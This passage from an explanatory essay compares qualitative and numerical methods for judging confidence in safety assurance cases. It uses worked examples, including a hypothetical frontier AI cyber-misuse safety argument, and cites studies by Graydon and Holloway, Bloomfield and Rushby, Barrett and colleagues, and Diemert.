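The assessor can then divide the claim however she likes without changing the result, but she still has to justify the weights. Graydon and Holloway note that the published arguments over hazards used equal weights wherever they gave any, with no advice on choosing others.

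### An incomplete list of hazards

Zhao and colleagues applied a Bayesian network to the argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. They were 90% confident that both hazards were gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85% figure. The last column of the table shows the results of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete.

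| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete would still be 86% confident in the system's safety. This is because the network relies on a table of assumed probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues themselves call "very arbitrary". If the list is incomplete, the table still gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate. Confidence in safety therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even if everyone knows that hazards are missing.

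Bloomfield and Rushby respond that reviewers would reject the argument in the bottom row as unsound. (They misquote the input as 0.01%, which gives them 0.009% instead of 0.09%.) They blame the standard network pattern and argue that a network has to reflect the dependencies in the particular argument.

Their rule does respond properly when confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 85%. The 0.09%, like the 17% for the seven-day claim, means that the argument gives its conclusion little support, not that the conclusion is almost certainly false.

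### What screening for soundness achieves

Screening has a clear advantage over averaging because reviewers judge each subclaim separately, so good proofs for 19 hazards cannot make up for a worthless proof for another. But the outcome depends on how well reviewers recognise a bad subclaim. They will probably agree to reject one at 5% and accept one at 95%, but may disagree about one at 70%, and a company that wants to deploy its system has a reason to judge subclaims leniently.

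As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the arguments reviewers receive contain a false subclaim, and that reviewers never reject a good argument. If they catch 80% of the bad arguments, about 8% of those they approve still contain a false subclaim. If they catch only half, about 18% do. The confidence calculation done after the review could give the same results in both cases, because it uses the assessors' figures for the subclaims that reviewers approved.

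Screening therefore solves the problem for weaknesses that reviewers recognise, and leaves the rest to human judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give no error rate for that judgement in their replies. One practitioner interviewed by Diemert and colleagues worried that engineers already trust peer review too much.

### Experiments on the numerical methods

Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment. Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 master's students in information technology, divided into three groups. Each student received five simple arguments with ratings for the premises, and rated the conclusions on a verbal scale. Some ratings were repeats, which let the researchers check whether a student gave the same answer twice.

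When a student rated the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the scale. The calculated ratings differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 steps.

Graydon and Holloway find this encouraging but see two main weaknesses. First, Cyra and Górski tuned and tested the calculation on the same ratings, so it might fit other arguments less well. Second, a few students rating simple arguments may not represent experienced assessors. Also, "accuracy" in this experiment meant agreement with the students, who could all have been wrong.

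Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and then surveyed them. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts were giving their expectations, since they had no measurements of the method's accuracy.

### What practitioners use

Diemert and colleagues recruited their 19 participants by inviting 29 people from their professional networks. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases in the automotive industry, including autonomous vehicles, and others in fields such as defence, aviation, rail and nuclear power.

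All 19 had used some form of review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Five described a stricter review of every reasoning step, similar to the iTest method. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, although another 13 knew of such methods.

Thirteen participants viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Eleven of the thirteen knew of the methods but had not used them on a real system. Of the two participants who had used them, one was positive and the other's answer was unclear. The negative opinions therefore reflect experienced engineers' impressions of the methods more than the methods' performance in use.

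Some participants argued that an unfounded number is worse than no number, because people may trust it too easily. Others doubted that a few numbers could capture the nuances of a case, or expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator.

The participants also named barriers to assessing confidence in general, by numerical or other methods.

| Barrier | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
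| Additional work | 13 |
| Inadequate guidance | 12 |
| Difficulty interpreting numerical results | 10 |
| Subjective results | 9 |
| Doubt about whether the assessment itself is trustworthy | 9 |
| Immature methods | 8 |
| Poor safety culture | 7 |
| Limited adoption of assurance cases | 6 |

The concern about work is understandable, since one numerical method that Graydon and Holloway describe requires at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence in the main argument. But a participant also complained about how much work it takes to review every step of a large case, and that review involves no numbers.

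An assessor who calculates a confidence of 0.82 may not know whether that is enough to deploy a system, or whether raising it to 0.87 would make a difference. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the papers on the twelve methods explained precisely how to turn a result into a decision. Only six of the 19 participants had used a confidence assessment to support a deployment decision, while 14 had used one to communicate with stakeholders.

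Interviews like these can show which methods engineers use and why they avoid others. Because the participants came from the researchers' own networks, the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. The interviews also can't show which methods are accurate, since engineers might avoid an accurate method because it takes too long or keep using an inaccurate one because regulators expect it. Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but a project team rarely finds out which accidents it has prevented.

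### Applying the same standard to qualitative methods

The most striking evidence in the interviews for searching for defeaters comes from the only participant with a positive opinion of numerical methods. The participant's organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

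This account shows that a defeater search can find problems that earlier work missed. It doesn't show that the method was responsible, because a second team might have found just as many in the same time by ordinary review. It also doesn't show how many problems remained. Graydon and Holloway did not accept a single successful example as proof that a numerical method works, and a single successful search is equally weak proof that a qualitative method works.

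Nair and colleagues' method includes four questions about a hazard log, the record of a system's known hazards: whether a different person checked the log, whether the team's manager is identified, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. In one of their counterexamples, Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who work independently, have attended the workshops and are well known to be incompetent. Their log could get top marks on all four questions, because the last one asks only whether information on competence exists. A checklist with the same questions and no calculation would have the same flaw.

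Cyra and Górski's experiment was also a small test of unaided judgement. A student given the same premises again could give a rating about one step away from the earlier one, which on their scale is the difference between "high confidence" and "very high confidence". Two different reviewers might differ by more, but the experiment did not measure that.

A study of reviewer agreement would need to record each reviewer's rating before any discussion. When Diemert and colleagues analysed their interviews, two analysts independently sorted the participants' statements into detailed themes. They agreed on 57% of the assignments before discussing them and 97% afterwards. Reviewers who discuss a safety case before rating it could likewise look much more consistent than their independent judgments were. Agreement reached after discussion may come from correcting mistakes or from one reviewer persuading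 the other.

The two case studies in *CoDefeater* are too few to estimate how often language models miss a serious flaw when they write defeaters. To measure this, researchers could plant known flaws in several arguments, have language models and human reviewers look for them, and compare how many each group finds. They would also have to count the false alarms and the hours people spend checking them.

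### Comparing ratings with actual safety

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for numerical methods, and these tests would suit qualitative methods equally well. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also lead to similar results. Systems with higher confidence ratings should have fewer accidents and incidents. A method could pass the first two tests without measuring anything, for example by rating every argument "medium".

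None of the three studies (the student experiment, the expert survey and the practitioner interviews) compared numerical or qualitative ratings with accidents. Graydon and Holloway also found no strong evidence that any of the twelve methods gives trustworthy results. This work therefore does not establish that either approach predicts actual safety.

Later methods have undergone more extensive checks. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) proposes Certus, a method in which assessors express their beliefs in phrases such as "very high belief" and a program combines them. Diemert examined the calculation's stability, sensitivity and ability to handle large arguments, and applied the method in a case study. Such checks could reveal faults like the insensitive hazard list, but researchers would need records from systems in use to find out whether higher ratings go with fewer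 accidents.

Records that compare ratings of safety arguments with later accidents are hard to get because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their arguments confidential. Suppose that 1% of systems with highly rated arguments and 3% of those with poorly rated ones have a serious incident each year. Researchers would need to follow more than 750 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even a clear difference might arise because careful companies both build safer systems and write better arguments. Reviewers could then predict safety from the quality of the writing without finding any flaws in the systems.

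Researchers could test some of the lower-level judgements much sooner. In the seven-day argument, an assessor could state before each unannounced drill how likely the staff are to detect the attack within a day. If she said 90% each time and the staff detected only 35 of 50 attacks in that time, she would clearly be overconfident, at least about staged attacks.

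## Choosing and combining the two approaches

The overconfident assessor can correct her figures after the 50 drills, but the staff will still miss three in ten attacks until the company improves the monitoring. New evidence and repairs to the argument or the system can reduce uncertainty, while a calculation mainly measures it and shows where it is.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but they think producing them can also improve a safety case. For example, someone who has to give a probability for the removal subclaim will probably ask who has the authority to order a shutdown, and the answer may lead to an objection that nobody had considered.

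### Trade-offs

| | Qualitative assessment | Quantitative assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Open-ended, because each answer can raise new objections | Comes on top of the review, and goes mostly into judging the evidence |
| Traceability | Readers can follow each objection and answer, but not how reviewers weighed them together | Readers can repeat the arithmetic, but the starting figures often rest on unexplained judgement |
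| Sensitivity to missing objections | A search may find them, but the record cannot show which ones it missed | They leave the result unchanged unless the assessor allows for them in a side-claim |
| False precision | Low, although vague words can hide disagreement | High when exact arithmetic starts from rough judgements |
| Comparability between systems | Poor, because each case has its own objections | Better, if assessors use the same rules and a similar level of detail |
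| Ease of manipulation | A developer can leave out serious objections and answer trivial ones | A developer can raise the starting figures slightly or choose a favourable rule |

The seven-day argument is an example of false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby give the product of the figures for its three subclaims as 21.772%, although Barrett and colleagues made up those figures and stated them to only one decimal place.

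It also shows how easily a developer could manipulate the result. If the developer raised each of the seven starting figures by five percentage points, reviewers might not object to any single change, but confidence in the parent claim would rise from 17% to 27%. Reviewers can make this harder by having assessors record their figures before anyone calculates the total, and by asking for a reason for every later change.

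Comparing two versions of one argument is more reliable than comparing two systems. Under the product rule, an error in a figure that both versions share doesn't change the ratio between their totals. If the 0.81 for revision is a tenth too high, for example, both totals are too high by the same proportion. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculations are most useful for "what if" comparisons, and that nobody should rely on the absolute value. Two companies' cases rarely share figures, and the more thorough case may score lower because it lists more conditions.

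### The order of assessment

The usual order in Assurance 2.0 is soundness, then defeaters, then numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby put defeaters before soundness in one passage of their 2025 report, but numbers still come last. The difference matters little in practice, because after a sustained defeater the developer has to revise the argument and reviewers have to check its soundness again.

The main reason is that a calculation can give a believable figure for an argument that doesn't work, as the executives' two-day delay showed. Barrett and colleagues call confidence figures meaningless for any claim that an open defeater leaves unsupported.

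The calculation can also give reviewers a reason to return to an earlier stage. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an argument that assumes certain failures will not happen when it would be better to assign them a probability. The seven-day argument might assume that the company can always reach the engineer on call. If an assessor judges the probability of this to be 97%, the developer could add a second engineer or make a claim about how often the shutdown will succeed.

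There are good reasons to keep a safety argument qualitative. The most critical systems need the greatest possible assurance effort, so a high confidence figure would not justify stopping early. Figures for a new technology also depend heavily on judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a more realistic aim may be "intersubjectivity", meaning that developers and regulators share a detailed understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them. Time spent debating whether to assign a subclaim 0.6 or 0.7 might also be better spent on another drill.

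A soundness check gives only a yes or no, so reviewers cannot use it to record that they barely accepted a subclaim. They can do that with numbers, which can also help a company decide where it can safely do less. Where a standard sets several levels of rigour, Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to have a rational basis for relaxing the requirements on less critical parts.

In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems and for assessing residual doubts. A safety case about catastrophic cyber misuse does not concern a less critical system. Assessors are least able to provide a reliable overall figure for such a case, even though executives may want one most there. It seems sensible for frontier AI developers to calculate confidence only when they can name a choice that the result would inform, such as which of two designs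 to develop, and otherwise to stop after searching for defeaters.

### Ranking objections

A safety team usually has more objections than it can investigate at once. The method that Barrett and colleagues propose for ordering them starts with objections that threaten the soundness of the argument. Next come those that would require the widest changes to the argument or the system, because such changes could make work on smaller objections useless. The team ranks the rest by a score:

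score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

Probability is the estimated chance that the defeater will be sustained. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes the defeater. Effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1. The team chooses the three weights in advance. Barrett and colleagues apply the formula to two defeaters in the seven-day argument. They use illustrative values, set each weight to 1, and use confidence in the parent claim as the impact.

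| | Past attacks stayed hidden for weeks | Executives may resist a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Possible change if sustained | Reduce the system's ability to cause novel attacks | Give an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions |

The team would therefore investigate the hidden attacks first. The formula gives higher priority to objections that are likely to be sustained because the team wants to find real flaws before it builds more of the case on them.

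Barrett and colleagues point out that the impacts here are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, so the impacts hardly affect the scores. They recommend testing how the ranking changes with different weights. Because the formula adds probability and impact, it can also give a high score to an objection that has no impact. An objection with a probability of 0.9, an impact of zero and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and come first. Multiplying probability by impact would avoid this and keep the two objections in the table in the same order, with scores of 0.10 and 0.02.

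Barrett and colleagues expect a team with few resources to give effort more weight, but raising that weight, w₃, divides every score by the same factor and so never changes the ranking. A team that wants effort to count for more could square the effort term instead.

The method also treats objections as independent, but a single test may help settle two of them, and changing the system in response to one may make another irrelevant. For instance, if the developer greatly reduced the system's ability to cause novel attacks, it would matter less whether executives hesitate to shut the system down. The availability of people and equipment can also override the score. If an outside specialist is free for only one week, the team should use that week for the objections that need her.

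The impact figures come from confidence calculations done while the defeaters are still open. Under Assurance 2.0, such calculations do not count as an assessment of the case. This does no harm if the team uses the figures only to plan its work and recalculates confidence after resolving the defeaters.

### When improving one step is not enough

The same kind of calculation can show that no single improvement will make an argument strong enough. The table starts from the three results for the seven-day argument (0.48 for detection, 0.81 for revision and 0.56 for removal) and leaves out the side-claim on sequence.

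| Improvement | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 | 22% |
| Detection raised to 80% | 0.80 × 0.81 × 0.56 | 36% |
| Removal raised to 80% | 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.80 | 31% |
| Both raised to 80% | 0.80 × 0.81 × 0.80 | 52% |
| Both certain | 1 × 0.81 × 1 | 81% |

Raising detection from 48% to 80% would take a lot of work, and confidence in the parent claim would still be only 36%. Improving removal helps less, since the result cannot exceed the 48% for detection. Assigning 0.8 to the side-claim on sequence lowers all these results by a fifth, so even perfect detection and removal would give only 65%.

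To reach 95% without the side-claim, the developer would need about 98.3% for each of the three subclaims. That is hard to imagine for detecting attacks nobody has seen before. The developer therefore has to redesign the argument, and probably the system too, so that safety no longer depends on all three steps working.

One option follows from the possible change in the first column of the earlier table. Suppose the developer restricts the system's most powerful cyber functions to customers it has vetted. The argument against serious harm from novel attacks then has two lines of support: other users get little help from the system, and the company can take it offline within seven days. If either would be enough to prevent serious harm, and an assessor gives the first an invented confidence of 80%, the product of doubts gives

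1 − 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.844.

Raising detection to 80% as well would lift this only to about 87%. The restriction does much more than better monitoring could do alone.

This result applies to a different claim, so confidence in the seven-day limit is still 22%, but the safety argument now depends less on it. The two lines could also fail together. For example, an attacker who steals a vetted customer's password would get past the restriction, and the monitoring staff might mistake the attack for that customer's normal work. If nobody can rule out such connections, the safe estimate is the larger of the two confidences, 80%. The developer would also need evidence that the restriction works, including how well the developer vets its customers.

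### The risk if the argument is wrong

The worst-case calculation for a claim that contains a probability set the chance of harm to 1 if the claim was false. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula, in which an assessor can use a lower figure:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in an argument that puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 10,000 a year, and thinks the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is

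0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000, six times the figure in the argument. The 5% doubt accounts for 84% of it.

Halving the risk in the argument to 1 in 20,000 would reduce the overall risk only to about 5.5 in 10,000, while halving either the doubt about the argument or the risk if it is wrong would reduce the overall risk to about 3.5 in 10,000. A company can therefore reduce the overall risk almost as much by limiting the damage from a mistaken argument as by improving the argument. It might release the system to fewer people at first, or help potential victims restore their systems quickly after an attack.

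*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Its example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

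They consider two objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than the estimate. They reply that when the estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The second is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. They agree, but point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail. A small remaining doubt can be acceptable if the risk it adds is low enough for the stakes.

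Estimating the chance of a flaw is difficult, so Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. In a case about cyber misuse, the theory might be that test results predict what attackers can do with the system. The model might be a particular description of how attackers work. With invented confidences of 0.99 for the theory, 0.97 for the model given the theory, and 0.99 for the calculations, confidence in the whole argument is

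0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95.

Calculations belong in this list because experts often get them wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Such errors may be too small to affect a conclusion, but a Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of its software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

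The risk if the argument is wrong (R₂) is usually even harder to estimate. If the assessor in the first example can only place it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the overall risk is between about 1.5 and 51 in 10,000. This range is too wide for a precise judgement, but a decision-maker can see that the argument's figure of 1 in 10,000 is not cautious.

The formula also shows that a weak argument lowers the estimated risk very little. In the seven-day argument, the probability that every part holds is about 17%. Even if the risk were zero when every part held, the overall risk would still be about 83% of the risk if some part failed. The company should therefore make its decision almost as if it had no such argument.

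### Verbal degrees of belief

Assessors can also use words, which may fit their knowledge better than exact figures. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) introduced the language behind the verbal method that Diemert developed further in his dissertation. The assessor gives each leaf claim a verbal level and each higher claim a short expression that determines how the levels below that claim combine.

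Each level represents a fuzzy set, which a value can belong to partly. On a simplified scale from 0 to 1, for example, 0.9 might belong fully to "high", 0.7 half to "high" and half to "medium", and 0.5 only to "medium". Assessors therefore don't have to choose an exact boundary between levels. The scale in Certus comes from possibility theory, which uses two quantities instead of one probability. The possibility of a claim measures how compatible the claim is with what the assessor knows, and its necessity measures how far that knowledge rules out the claim being false. A claim nobody has investigated is fully possible but has zero necessity, so Certus, like subjective logic, can separate ignorance from disbelief.

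Diemert and Weber describe two ready-made ways of combining levels. MIN gives the parent claim the lowest level among its subclaims, and FUSE gives roughly their average. If an assessor rates detection "low", revision "high" and removal "medium", the seven-day claim gets "low" under MIN and about "medium" under FUSE. MIN is the better choice here because the claim depends on all three subclaims. Assessors can also write their own conditions, such as keeping the parent claim at "low" until detection reaches "high".

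With MIN, an argument doesn't lose confidence just because it is long. If seven necessary claims are all rated "high", so is the parent claim, whereas multiplying seven probabilities of 95% gives 70%. The drawback is that small doubts don't add up, so an argument with 110 necessary claims at "high" would also be rated "high", although the chance that something is wrong grows with every claim. FUSE, like other averages, can hide a weak subclaim. The choice of rule therefore matters as much in Certus as it does with numbers, although a reviewer can read the rule beside the claim and question it.

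Diemert combines the language with a ten-step method that includes both kinds of assessment. He lists setting the deployment criteria before recording and assessing challenges and rating the evidence. Following this order makes it harder for the team to choose a threshold that the case has already met. After deployment, the team sets criteria for continued operation, monitors belief and decides how to respond to changes. Ratings can depend on live measurements. For example, the level for detection might drop to "low" automatically when an unannounced drill takes the staff more than a day.

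Diemert varied the depth and breadth of arguments to test the stability of the calculated belief. He also checked whether the language could express different kinds of argument, and added performance indicators to his case study, gVent. He says the results demonstrate that Certus has the properties a trustworthy method needs.

These checks can't show whether two assessors would choose the same word for the same evidence, or whether claims rated "very high" are true more often than claims rated "high".

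### Communicating confidence

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, an assessment gave the plan a "fair chance". Bloomfield and Rushby, citing the statistician David Spiegelhalter, report that people interpreted the phrase differently and that this contributed to a major strategic failure. If one official takes "fair chance" to mean 30% and another takes it to mean 60%, they can agree on the wording without noticing that they disagree about how likely the plan is to succeed. Readers can also interpret Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" risk differently without noticing.

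Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, would perform at low temperatures. Managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, were misleading because they understated the uncertainty and left out the probability of catastrophic failure.

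Better data might not have been available, since the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that people have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. Decision-makers have to use such rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice, but they can ask to see the engineers' objections alongside any figure.

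Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar combination for executives. They propose a summary diagram showing ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence, with a short written explanation. High scientific agreement requires reviewers with different incentives, so a developer's own staff could not provide it alone.

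In their example diagram, numerical confidence is low. They expect the same in realistic cases and think it would rightly lead executives to ask questions. The reviewers need an answer ready, because an executive who sees "17%" could wrongly conclude that the company has an 83% chance of missing the seven-day limit.

Barrett and colleagues also want the summary to define terms such as "unacceptable risk", which could mean that the probability of losses above a stated sum exceeds a stated limit. They advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because the positive wording may encourage people to take risks. Giving both figures would be more neutral. Evaluators can add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, in which they explain their judgement, the doubts they explored and the evidence that would prove them wrong.

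For the seven-day argument, a short summary based on the illustrative figures might contain these points:

- The probability that every part of the argument holds is about 17%, and detection is the weakest part.
- Past novel attacks stayed hidden for weeks, and nobody has shown that this company would find them sooner.
- There is no reliable limit on the harm an attack could do before anyone detects it.
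- Restricting the most powerful cyber functions would reduce the risk more than further work on the shutdown procedure.

An executive can act on these points without understanding the calculation. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such summaries in randomised trials and keeping the people who designed them out of the feedback rounds. A company could give half of a group of managers only the 17% figure and the other half the full summary, then ask each manager which part of the argument is weakest and whether to release the system.
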